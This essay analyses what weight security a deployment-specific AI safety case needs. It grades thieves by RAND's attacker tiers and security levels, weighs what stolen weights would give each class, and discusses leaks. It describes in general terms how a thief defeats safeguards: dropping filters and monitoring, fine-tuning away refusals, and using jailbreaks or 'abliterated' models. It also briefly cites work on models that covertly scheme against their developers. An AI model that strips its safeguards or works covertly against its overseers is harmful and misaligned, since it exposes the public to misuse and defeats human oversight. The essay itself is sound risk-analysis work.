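# How much weight security a closed-deployment AI safety argument needs, and against which attackers

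## Closed-deployment safety arguments, attacker tiers and security levels

Most of the strongest AI models run only on computers that their developers control. Customers send requests through a website or programming interface and receive answers, but not the model itself. The model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer produced by training on huge quantities of text and other data. Anyone with a copy of the file can run the model and change it.

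Developers have always had a commercial reason to keep model weights private, and safety has since become another. Some models could help a person do great harm. Their developers argue that selling access is still safe because people can use the models only through a guarded service. This argument holds only while certain attackers cannot steal the weights.

In engineering, a safety case is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) examines how this practice, already used in six British industries, might apply to catastrophic risks from AI. Under its proposal, the developer describes the system and its setting, names the outcomes that must not happen, and breaks the claim that they will not happen into smaller claims, until each can rest on a test or an expert's judgement.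 The developer also states a deployment window (the period the case covers before it must be reassessed) and a tolerable probability of catastrophe, for which the paper gives 0.1% as an example.

The deployment setting is part of what a safety case claims. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* likewise describes safety cases as arguments about specific systems in given deployment contexts. A case for a model accessed through a service therefore supports no conclusion about the same model running on someone else's computer.

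### Arguing from the service or from the model

Suppose a developer's tests show that its new chat model, without safeguards, could coach someone with no laboratory training through making a dangerous pathogen. The developer still wants to sell access, since nearly all the model's uses are harmless.

If the tests had come out the other way, the developer could have made what Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues call an inability argument. A red team (people who think and act like attackers) works out how someone might cause the catastrophe if anyone could download the model. It designs stand-in tasks that are no harder than those plans, then retrains the model to do them. If the model still fails, the developer has a weights-level claim, meaning a safety claim that holds no matter who has the weights. Theft would then cost the developer money but would not weaken the safety argument.

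Once the result shows that the model could give dangerous help, the developer has to argue that filters, monitoring and checks on users stop people from getting it. This argument is deployment-specific because it relies on how the developer serves the model, so it fails for anyone who holds the weights.

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) separate measures that gate a capability from measures that shape it. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is gating. It changes the weights, but it doesn't count as weights-level protection because the model still has the harmful knowledge. Shaping aims to leave the model without that knowledge, either by removing the relevant material from the training data or by erasing the knowledge afterwards (unlearning). Only shaping could support a weights-level claim, and they report that current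 unlearning methods are fragile and that the effectiveness of data removal is an open question. A developer who relied on either would still have to show that the model lacks the knowledge after a determined attempt to retrain it.

### What a thief removes

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues wrote a full deployment-specific argument for a hypothetical developer in a similar position, so their list of safeguards is convenient to examine. Once a thief has copied the weights to other machines, the safeguards stop working as follows.

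1. The filters go at no cost. In the service, one classifier (a model trained to spot harmful text) reads each request before the main model gets it, and another reads the request and the answer together before anything reaches the user. Both are separate programs that run beside the model, and the thief does not run them.
2. Monitoring, identity checks and bans go at the same moment. The imaginary developer makes users prove who they are, bans those who keep sending suspicious requests, and reports the worst cases to the authorities. All of this depends on the user having an account. The thief has none, and nobody at the company sees the requests.
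3. Refusals take some work, because they are in the weights. The thief trains the model a little further on examples in which it answers what it used to refuse. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, this takes relatively few examples and leaves the model's capabilities intact.
4. Later patches never arrive. The developer buys up newly found jailbreaks (prompts that get past the safeguards) and retrains the model and its classifiers against them every 24 hours. The stolen copy stays as it was on the day of the theft.

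A thief may be able to skip the retraining by stealing a version of the model already trained to help with everything. The developer in the example has to keep such a version on its systems, at least for a while, because it measures how well its safeguards work by comparing that version's answers with what the red team extracts from the guarded model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends protecting every stage of a model from training data onwards, including classifiers, though it describes the finished weights as attackers' likely first target.

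A thief who has the weights needs little else to run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists two things. One is computing power, at an estimated cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words) for the models of 2024. The other is the model's architecture, the design into which the weights fit, which a thief might work out from the structure of the weights. A frontier model's weights can take up terabytes, which is too much to run on a home computer, but someone who wants help with a single project needs far fewer answers than a company with millions of customers.

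The example case also contains a small mathematical model that makes the loss precise. Let $p(t)$ be the probability that a would-be attacker succeeds after putting in time $t$, let $Q$ be the number of useful requests the attacker can make per day, and let $E(r)$ be the total time spent getting past the safeguards in order to have $r$ requests answered. Then

$$p_{\text{guarded}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{unguarded}}(r/Q)$$

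An attacker can get as far with the guarded model as with the unguarded one, but it takes longer. In an invented example, a project that needs 600 requests at 20 a day takes 30 days with the unguarded model. If getting past the safeguards adds half a day for every ten requests, the same project takes 60 days, and some people who would have spent one month will not spend two. The safety case depends on that delay. For someone who holds the weights, $E(r)$ is only the time it took to steal and retrain the model, however many requests they then make.

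Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues also simulate a jailbreak that works on every request and so suddenly defeats all the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the developer's threshold, because attackers need time to finish their projects. The developer has promised to react within one month, restricting access as a last resort. Theft also removes all the safeguards for whoever holds the copy, but the developer cannot then restrict access, because it cannot switch off a model on someone else's machine. Unlike a public jailbreak, which helps every user at once, a theft at first helps only the thief, so the added risk depends heavily on who the thief is and what happens to the copy.

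### The premise about theft

A deployment-specific argument therefore has to include a claim that the weights will stay in the developer's control. In the example case, this is the outline's last claim, that safeguards will remain in place for the duration of the deployment. The evidence for it is the developer's procedural commitments and a one-line judgement that nobody outside the company seems both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. The brevity is understandable because the paper is a sketch about how to test safeguards. For a real model with a dangerous capability, the security part of the argument would depend entirely on that one line.

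*Safety Cases* explicitly requires developers to justify the assumption that outside actors will not steal the weights. As evidence, it suggests having independent auditors attack the developer's security. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), which covers models that might covertly work against their developers, adds that leaking the insights needed to rebuild the system would do as much damage as theft of the weights. It calls for security in proportion to the interest of possible adversaries, from insiders to nation-states.

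The general premise is that no attacker from a named set (the excluded attackers) obtains the weights, or the means to reproduce the model, during a named period. The argument must specify both the set and the period. A developer that leaves the set open is claiming that nobody could steal the weights. No company can show this, and the case may not require it if some thieves would never cause the harm in question. The period may differ from the deployment window, because weights that a company has retired but still stores are as useful to a thief as before, and a theft during the window can lead to harm after it closes.

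Some arithmetic shows how strong the premise may have to be. The total risk of catastrophe is at most the risk through the service plus the risk from theft, which is the chance of a theft multiplied by the chance that a theft leads to catastrophe. If the service uses up half of the 0.1% ceiling from *Safety Cases*, and one theft in ten by an excluded attacker would end in catastrophe, the chance of such a theft over the whole period must stay below 0.5%.

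There is little public evidence of how likely model weights are to be stolen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, although other breaches at leading AI companies had come to light. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The lack of known thefts is little reassurance about state attackers, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

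### Five tiers of attacking operation

To name a set of attackers, a developer needs a way to grade them. RAND's scale is the usual reference, and both the Google DeepMind paper and the paper on scheming cite it. RAND built it from published material and interviews with 32 people, including government security specialists, security staff at AI companies and experts on insider threats. It has five tiers of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, each describing an operation roughly comparable to, or less capable than, the following.

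| Tier | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and prior access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One person broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure; no prior access to the target |
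| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced security professionals; or an insider with far fewer resources and less expertise | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no prior access; an insider has significant access to sensitive resources |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in fields such as cybersecurity, human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, plus state resources such as legal cover and interception of communications |
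| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access developed over decades, plus state resources |

The names of the tiers are only illustrations, and RAND says that the figures override them. The table grades operations, so the same organisation can appear in several rows. A skilled hacking group that launches a standard attack against the whole internet counts as OC1, and a capable group working on a low-priority target counts as OC2. RAND estimates that the most cyber-capable states can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year and reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. Whether "China" or "a criminal gang" could steal a model therefore depends partly on how much the organisation would spend on that particular theft.

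The scale is also a simplification, as RAND acknowledges. It combines money, skill, headcount, infrastructure and prior access into a single ranking, and each tier includes the capacities of all the tiers below it. The ranking fits least well at OC3, where RAND grouped disgruntled employees with crime syndicates because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. The descriptions of state operations mostly assume a foreign state acting in secret. RAND warns that a company has a much harder time than the tiers suggest if its own government is willing to use its powers against it at home.

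### Five levels of protection

RAND defines each of its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker tier that a system at that level should thwart. The wording of the definitions differs from level to level.

| Level | What a system at this level should achieve | Tier | A few of the measures in RAND's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Can likely thwart amateur attempts | OC1 | Multifactor authentication; access logs |
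| SL2 | Can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts | OC2 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats | OC3 | Staff reach the weights only through software that hinders copying; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | OC4 | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
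| SL5 | Could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations of the most cyber-capable states | OC5 | Weights on a completely isolated network, except for production use; eight independent layers |

RAND defines the levels up to SL4 by the operations a system will "likely" stop, and attaches no number to the word. The SL5 definition is weaker, requiring only that someone "could plausibly" claim the system stops them. The definitions of SL2, SL4 and SL5 also cover only "most" operations of the tier. On any ordinary reading, a system that will "likely" stop an operation may still let one in ten through. A developer who needs a much smaller figure, such as the 0.5% in the arithmetic above, therefore also has to argue that few such operations will take place. RAND similarly notes that its estimates of how feasible each kind of attack is describe a single operation, and that many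 attempts raise the odds that one succeeds.

People who speak of "SL3 security" often confuse the level (the table's second column) with its benchmark (the fourth). A level is defined by which attackers fail to steal the weights, and its benchmark lists the measures that RAND's experts thought roughly sufficient, as a minimum, to achieve that. RAND drew up the lists by taking 38 ways of stealing weights and placing each countermeasure at the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly use the method it counters. It then adjusted the result over several rounds with its experts. Each list includes everything on the lists before it.

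A developer can implement every control on RAND's list for a security level and still be vulnerable to the attackers that level is meant to stop. RAND gives the example of an extra, poorly protected copy of the weights, which undoes an otherwise thorough system. A developer can also stop those attackers with measures that are not on the list. For these reasons, RAND calls its benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A company that reports meeting SL3 may mean that it has the listed controls in place, or that a capable team tried to steal the weights as an OC3 attacker would and failed. Only the second bears directly on a safety case's premise that the weights are secure.

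The higher the security level, the less certain it is that meeting RAND's benchmark will stop the attackers it targets. RAND's experts largely agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2 and differed over details at SL3, but they disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. A safety case can therefore rely on a benchmark with some confidence if it must exclude OC3 attackers, but there is no agreed benchmark for excluding OC5 attackers.

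RAND says its security levels "do not, in and of themselves, imply what security outcomes are required", so a developer can't tell from them alone which level its model needs. RAND lists considerations for choosing a level, including what the model can do, whether those abilities threaten national security or competitiveness, and whether people can already get comparable abilities elsewhere, but it gives no procedure for getting from these to a level. The developer with the pathogen-coaching model has to start from the capability claim, meaning what the model could help someone do and whom it could help. A state with its own weapons laboratories is far better placed to steal the weights than a small group without a trained biologist, but it would gain little from coaching meant for beginners, whereas the small group might gain a great deal.

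## Working out which thieves could cause the harm

Working out which thieves could cause the harm requires a capability claim that specifies the people and the task, such as "With this model, a few people with undergraduate science degrees could make and release a known pathogen." Capability claims are often too vague for this. "The model knows dangerous biology," for example, doesn't help identify whom to keep away from the weights.

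The claim also needs a baseline, because help matters only if people could not have managed without it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which defines the capabilities that call for extra safeguards, covers only harms that are "net new". A harm is net new if the same kind of attacker could not have caused it at the same scale or cost with existing tools, such as those of 2021. Anthropic's equivalent, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), compares its threshold for novel weapons with a world in which the best AI models are those of 2023. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a world without generative AI as its baseline.

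Fixed baselines stop a threshold from drifting as AI improves, but they are a poor measure of what a thief gains. A thief in 2026 can already download capable open-weight models (models whose developers publish the weights), so stolen weights add only the capabilities those models lack. For security purposes, the claim should describe what the model offers beyond the best free alternative. Google partly allows for this and may accept weaker security for a model if other publicly available models with weaker security have similar capabilities.

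### Three questions for each class of attacker

With the claim in this form, the developer can go through the possible thieves. RAND's tiers are a reasonable starting list, but the developer has to split them by purpose, because RAND puts hackers, disgruntled employees and terrorists together in OC3, and few of them want mass deaths. For each class, the developer assumes the theft has already happened and asks three questions.

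1. Could the attacker run the model? This takes enough computing power for the job, and someone able to set the model up.
2. Would the attacker gain something it lacks? The model has to supply knowledge, skill or labour that the attacker does not have and could not get more easily elsewhere.
3. Would the attacker do the harm? It needs a motive, the other means (a laboratory, materials, a way to reach the target), and too little fear of the consequences to hold back.

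If the answer to all three questions is yes, the class belongs on the list of attackers that security must keep out. One clear no is enough to leave it off. A doubtful answer should count as a yes, because the developer is the one claiming that the model is safe.

### What it costs to run stolen weights

The answer to *Could the attacker run the model?* is roughly the same for most capability claims. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on disguising how weights are arranged in GPU memory, claims that a competitor could serve a stolen model at "negligible marginal cost", but gives no figure. That description is fair relative to the cost of training, but a small group would have to pay from a small budget, so the cost is worth estimating.

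Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from early 2026, can serve as a stand-in. It has about a trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). A trillion parameters take up 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each, or 500 gigabytes in a common compressed format that uses half a byte each. A typical AI server has eight graphics processors and, with 141 gigabytes of memory on each, can hold 1,128 gigabytes. One server is therefore enough, and the compressed format leaves plenty of room for the text the model is working on.

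Suppose a cloud company rents out these processors for $3 an hour each, though the real price could easily be half or double that. At $3, the server costs $24 an hour, or about $17,500 for a month of continuous use. A model five times the size would need about five servers and cost nearly $90,000 a month.

The 600 requests in the previous section's invented project need far less than a month of continuous machine use. If each answer runs to 5,000 tokens and the server produces 30 tokens a second, the project takes 28 hours of machine time and costs about $670. At RAND's 2024 estimate of the cost per token, it would cost less than $15, but that estimate is closer to what a company pays when many users share the machine.

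Set against RAND's budgets, the rental price gives the following.

| Tier | Budget for the operation | What the same sum would rent |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | $1,000 | One server for under two days |
| OC2 | $10,000 | One server for 17 days |
| OC3 | $1 million | One server for nearly five years |
| OC4 | $10 million | About 48 servers for a year |
| OC5 | $1 billion | About 4,750 servers for a year |

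These budgets are for the theft, so the table is only a rough guide to what each attacker could spend on using the model. An amateur might spend everything on the break-in and have nothing left for the server. A state that spends $10 million on stealing a model may be willing to spend a hundred times as much on using it. Still, an attacker in the lowest tier could pay for a small project, and a cloud company might not notice. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, observes that misuse is harder to monitor on local or rented machines than on a developer's service.

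Running costs would stop almost no thief from causing a harm that depends on advice to a few people. They matter when the harm requires thousands of copies of the model working at once, as automated AI research might.

### Help for people with basic training to make known weapons

Anthropic's threshold covers AI systems that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Its system cards call this CB-1. OpenAI's High level for biology and chemistry similarly covers models that give "novice" actors meaningful help that enables them to create known threats.

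A state with a weapons programme can be ruled out because it would gain little from the model. It could run the model easily, but it already has microbiologists, chemists, laboratories and working methods of its own. A state without a programme might save some time, although it could also hire people or send students abroad.

Criminal groups would learn something from the model, but a group that makes its money from extortion has little reason to start an epidemic. This "no" is less certain than the one for a state, because it depends on motive, and motives vary within a group. For a small group that wants mass deaths and has no trained biologist, the answer to all three questions is yes. The same is true of a lone individual with that aim who somehow obtains the weights.

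Theft may also matter less here than it first appears. When Anthropic narrowed the list of thieves its security standard had to stop, in May 2025, it argued that this harm depends on large numbers of people having an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely than theft to cause that. Each group of beginners has a poor chance of success, so the total risk depends on how many groups try, and a thief who keeps the weights private adds only one group. This argument fails if the thief publishes the weights.

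The best public evidence on how much beginners would gain from a model is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant techniques. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the volunteers worked without guidance on five laboratory tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a virus not known to cause disease. The researchers gave 77 randomly chosen volunteers the web and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the web, with AI tools blocked on their devices. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the volunteers who used them had roughly what a thief would have, apart from any refusals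 trained into the weights.

Four of the 77 people with AI help (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. More people with AI help succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), and they did so about six days sooner, though the difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI help multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI help could therefore have lowered the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

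So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The volunteers did the tasks separately and did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so we can't tell from the results whether anyone could have completed a whole project. A determined thief might learn to use the model better than people with four hours' training, although the volunteers who used AI most did no better at growing cells than the rest. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, partly because models have improved since. A developer could cite the trial to argue that mid-2025 models gave beginners a modest gain at most. But the trial is too weak to establish that beginners couldn't cause the harm with a 2026 model whose tests suggest it can coach them.

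### Help for expert teams to make novel weapons

The threshold for novel weapons in Anthropic's policy, CB-2, concerns a better-equipped attacker. It applies when a model can stand in for the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier to developing new chemical or biological weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. The policy describes the team that would benefit as having millions of dollars and help from people with recent doctorates from top universities. Without the model, the team would also have to recruit one of the few hundred leading specialists in the world.

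Which thieves could cause the harm depends on the claim. The threshold assumes a team that can do skilled laboratory work and needs only the rarest kind of advice. A state with a modest weapons programme fits that description closely, and Anthropic's March 2025 version of the policy named "moderately resourced state programs" as the ones that would benefit. A rich terrorist organisation with a few trained scientists also fits, but a lone beginner probably does not.

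It is harder to decide whether the most advanced states belong on the list. They may already employ some of the specialists, so they would gain less from stealing the model. But specialists are few and work slowly, and a model that could do their work would let a programme pursue many designs at once. A weapon that spreads like COVID-19 would also reach the population of the state that released it, which is a reason not to use one. A state might still develop one, though, and an accident during development could be a catastrophe. Because doubtful answers count as yes, these states stay on the list.

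OpenAI's Critical level for biology has two alternative conditions, and they imply different lists of attackers who could cause the harm. The first is that the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. The second is that a model connected to laboratory equipment completes the whole process of making a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. The attacker then doesn't need to be an expert, so the list also includes groups of beginners with access to an automated laboratory.

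The trial with beginners can't show how much expert teams would gain, and may understate it. Hong and colleagues suggest that people with domain knowledge ask models better questions and notice wrong answers, and they contrast their result with demonstrations in which AI systems sped up trained researchers' work. The companies' frameworks contain reasoning about state weapons programmes but no measurements.

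### Offensive cyber capability

A claim about hacking needs to be split into parts before the questions can be answered clearly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the danger as models that either lower the barriers to entry for malicious actors or increase the impact an attack can achieve. Lower barriers would help a beginner, while a skilled organisation has already passed them and would benefit from larger or more numerous attacks.

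OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It rates a model Critical if, given suitable tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them with no human involved. A model also counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. These definitions may change, because Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework they come from.

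Models have reached this level. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, OpenAI named Astra its first model rated Critical in cybersecurity. On 5 November it released a specialised model with the same rating, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI said the model helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. These are OpenAI's own figures and come from work by its researchers, so they are poor evidence of what an unskilled thief would achieve.

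For criminals, the answer to all three questions is yes. An OC3 syndicate can afford a month of server time, the model would do work they now pay skilled people to do, and they already attack hospitals and companies for money. Whether the result would be a catastrophe or a lot of ordinary crime depends on the scale. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

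A stolen model that produces hundreds of new attacks would help even a leading state, because it would replace the attacks the state loses as defenders find and fix the flaws. Two observations from RAND suggest that the state would gain less than a gang. RAND lists direct access to unknown flaws "at scale" among the methods of the strongest attackers, although its experts disagreed a good deal about how feasible this was. It also points out that states reuse attack tools, so each additional operation costs much less than developing the tools. The claim about greater impact therefore applies to leading states, but the claim about lower barriers does not.

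Google accepts that well-resourced states might want such a model, but expects automated defence and social adaptation to limit the damage after a theft. The Linux work offers some support for this, since CNA reports that OpenAI sent 304 critical findings, with proposed fixes, to the software's maintainers. Fixes leave a thief fewer flaws to exploit, but how much they reduce the danger depends on how quickly the owners of old and neglected systems install them. Hospitals and water companies have many such systems.

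### Automating AI research

The fourth kind of claim concerns help given to organisations that build AI. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers for no more than five times what they cost. It also considers it met if the rate of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of the automation of research, in a way that looks likely to lead to still faster progress. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If models' effective computing power normally grows ninefold a year, it would instead grow about 81-fold.

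OpenAI's High level is far lower, equivalent to giving every researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Its Critical level is full automation. One sign of that is models improving by a full generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months.

A state that would gain little from stealing the beginners' chemistry tutor would gain a great deal from stealing a model that can do AI research. Its weapons scientists already know how to make known weapons, but few states have enough top AI researchers to keep up with the leading companies, and the model would give it the equivalent of thousands at once. Google warns that an actor with adequate computing power could use a fully automated AI researcher to reach much more dangerous capabilities in a short time. The thief could then build its own model for designing weapons or attacking networks,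 with no safeguards at any stage. A rival AI company also belongs on the list of thieves who could cause the harm, for the same reason.

This time, the cost of running the model excludes some attackers. If useful research takes 1,000 copies working around the clock and one server can run 20 of them, an attacker needs 50 servers, which cost nearly $900,000 a month on the earlier assumptions. An OC3 group would use up its whole theft budget in about five weeks. The research also needs processors for experiments and for training new models, which would cost far more. Small groups can therefore run a copy of the model, but not a research operation large enough to make it dangerous.

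Even a state might gain less from stolen weights than this suggests. Google expects early acceleration to come from systems of models built into a company's way of working, so the weights alone would give a thief only part of the benefit. That seems right for a model that works as an assistant, but less so at full automation, because a model that can do any researcher's work can presumably help rebuild the surrounding system.

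Whether the attacker would do the harm depends mostly on governance in this case. A state or rival company could do it without wishing to kill anyone, by pushing ahead quickly with weak safeguards or by using its lead to coerce others. Anthropic argues that developers bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights. Without such a regime, a company can't confidently rule out harm from any organisation that has the computing power.

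### Being good at stealing and being likely to do harm

RAND's tiers rank operations by their ability to steal, but operations that are better at stealing can be less likely to do harm. Google applies this reasoning to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It judges that the low-to-medium-resourced actors its models would help most are unlikely to pose a substantial theft threat at the level of OC3.

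Split by class of attacker, the earlier bound on the risk from theft becomes:

$$R_{\text{theft}} \le \sum_i p_i\, h_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the chance that class $i$ steals the weights during the period the argument covers, and $h_i$ is the added chance of catastrophe once it has them. Suppose, for the model that coaches beginners, that a leading state has a 10% chance of stealing the weights and would then add one chance in 10,000 of a catastrophe. The state contributes 0.001% to the total risk. A small extremist group might have only a 0.5% chance of stealing them, perhaps by hiring hackers, but might then add one chance in ten. The group contributes 0.05%, which is 50 times as much as the state and all that the previous section's arithmetic left for theft.

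These numbers are invented, and the conclusion assumes that the state doesn't share its copy of the weights. If it does, $h_i$ has to include whatever the recipients do. The developer may still have commercial or national-security reasons to keep the state out, but the safety argument doesn't depend on doing so.

The states best able to steal the weights also have the computing power to use them for automated AI research and the most to gain from doing so. A safety claim about automated AI research therefore requires the strongest security from a developer.

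### Whether uplift estimates are good enough to leave anyone out

One objection is that nobody knows $h_i$ well enough to drop any class of thief. Before the trial in Boston, subject-matter experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of the volunteers without AI help would finish the core tasks, and 27% of those with it. Both figures were far too high, and the expected gap did not appear. If specialists can miss by that much on a controlled laboratory exercise, a company's private judgement about a secret weapons programme deserves little trust. Thresholds for AI research are even vaguer. The forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that OpenAI has no working definition of a "generational improvement" and no figure for "several months". A developer that wrongly drops a class also cannot correct the mistake after a theft. On this view,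 the only safe course is to secure the weights against every class.

However, keeping everyone out means stopping OC5 operations, which RAND judged in 2024 was not yet possible. Every model with a dangerous capability would therefore fail the rule, including one that could help only beginners. Some people would accept that and withhold all such models. Anyone who wouldn't has to distinguish between attackers, and needs to know which distinctions hold up despite the uncertainty.

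Ruling out some thieves doesn't require an uplift estimate. A state with experienced microbiologists gains little from a model that tutors beginners, however well it teaches, because the state already has the expertise. Likewise, a small group without the processors to train AI models gains little from help with training them.

Where an answer depends on an estimate, the developer can use the pessimistic end, and should keep any class of attacker that drops off the list only on the central estimate. If a group of beginners has one chance in 1,000 of success without the model, multiplying that chance by 1.42 adds 0.04 percentage points and multiplying it by 2.62 adds 0.16. Applying a ratio for single tasks to a whole project is a rough simplification, and newer models may raise the chance by more than either figure. Still, the fourfold difference between these increases is much smaller than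 the thousandfold gap in $h_i$ between the state and the extremist group in the example above.

The reply doesn't remove the uncertainty about which claim is true of the model. A developer may believe that its model can only tutor beginners when, with better prompting or some extra training, the model could do a specialist's work. States would then belong on the list of thieves who could cause the harm. So before leaving states off, the developer also has to test whether the claim about novel weapons is true of the model, using people who try as hard as a state's own scientists would. If the tests can't rule that claim out, the developer has to use the list of thieves that goes with it.

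The objection largely holds for cyber and AI research. Several classes of attacker plainly have the motive and the means, and no measurement like the Boston trial puts an upper bound on what they would gain. A developer can still exclude attackers who couldn't afford to run AI research, but it can't justify excluding a leading state on the grounds that the state would gain little.

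## Onward transfer and how long the weights must stay secret

The list of dangerous thieves has so far assumed that each thief keeps the weights. On that assumption, a state with its own microbiologists stays off the list for the model that coaches beginners. But if the state leaks, sells, loses or gives away its copy, a small extremist group could get the model without attacking the developer. Because of this onward transfer, a claim about novices can fail because a state stole the weights.

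The earlier bound on the risk from theft can include it. For each class of attacker $i$, split the added chance of catastrophe into two parts:

$$h_i = u_i + q_i H$$

Here $u_i$ is the chance of catastrophe from the thief's own use, $q_i$ is the chance that the thief's copy becomes public while it still matters, and $H$ is the chance of catastrophe that publication would add. For the leading state in the earlier example, the chance of theft was 10% and $u_i$ was 0.01%. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that its copy becomes public, and that publication would add a 10% chance of catastrophe. The 10% figure is probably low, because publication would help every extremist group at once. The state's contribution to the total risk then rises from 0.001% to 0.051%, slightly more than the whole allowance for theft. To reduce it to 0.01%, the developer would have to argue that the chance of the state's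 copy becoming public is less than 1%, and nobody has the data to support a figure that small.

Once the weights are public, one person can train out the refusals for everybody. Peter Garraghan, whose company Mindgard tests AI systems for weaknesses, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an "abliterated" version, altered so that it stops refusing (*Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*). Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 models under that term.

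### Leaks of models and of hacking tools

RAND counts one or two leaks of leading models, and each came from someone who had been given access. In late February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the anonymous message board 4chan, and Meta could not recall the copies. In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed copy of one of the company's older models.

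These files were small by current standards. The largest LLaMA model takes up about 130 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and Miqu took up about 50, while a frontier model can take up terabytes. RAND expects that size to make theft easier to monitor or prevent, which is reasonable while the weights are on the developer's network, where staff can watch for large transfers. Size offers much less protection once the weights have left that network, because a terabyte fits on a portable drive and takes about 22 hours to send at 100 megabits per second. Moonshot AI already publishes models of about that size for anyone to download. Neither leaked model could have given the kind of dangerous help at issue here, so the two cases are evidence of how fast copies spread, not of the harm that follows.

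The closest precedent for a state losing control of something dangerous is the Shadow Brokers leak. In August 2016, a group using that name began publishing hacking tools that security researchers traced to the US National Security Agency (NSA). Nobody has publicly established how the group got them. On 14 April 2017 it released EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. On 12 May, attackers launched WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread between machines and locked the files on some 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. The US and UK governments later blamed North Korea. If they are right, a tool that the NSA had every reason to guard reached a hostile state through an unknown intermediary.

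Weights should be easier to guard than these tools in some ways. The NSA's files were thousands of times smaller than a frontier model. Its operators also had to send a tool to the computer they were attacking, where the victim might capture it, whereas a state can run stolen weights entirely on its own servers. The newest files in the first leaked batch seemed to date from 2013, about three years before they appeared. An unfixed Windows flaw is still useful after three years, but by then an AI model has usually been surpassed by newer ones.

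### Whether a state would guard what it stole

A state has good reasons to keep stolen weights to itself. Publishing them would end its advantage over other countries and give the model to groups hostile to it. It would also alert the developer to the theft, and perhaps to the method, and the state would probably lose its access. Mensch said that Mistral's leaked copy was watermarked, so a published file might reveal where it was stolen. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, speculated to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that it was quite possible the Chinese had very good AI systems they had not shown.

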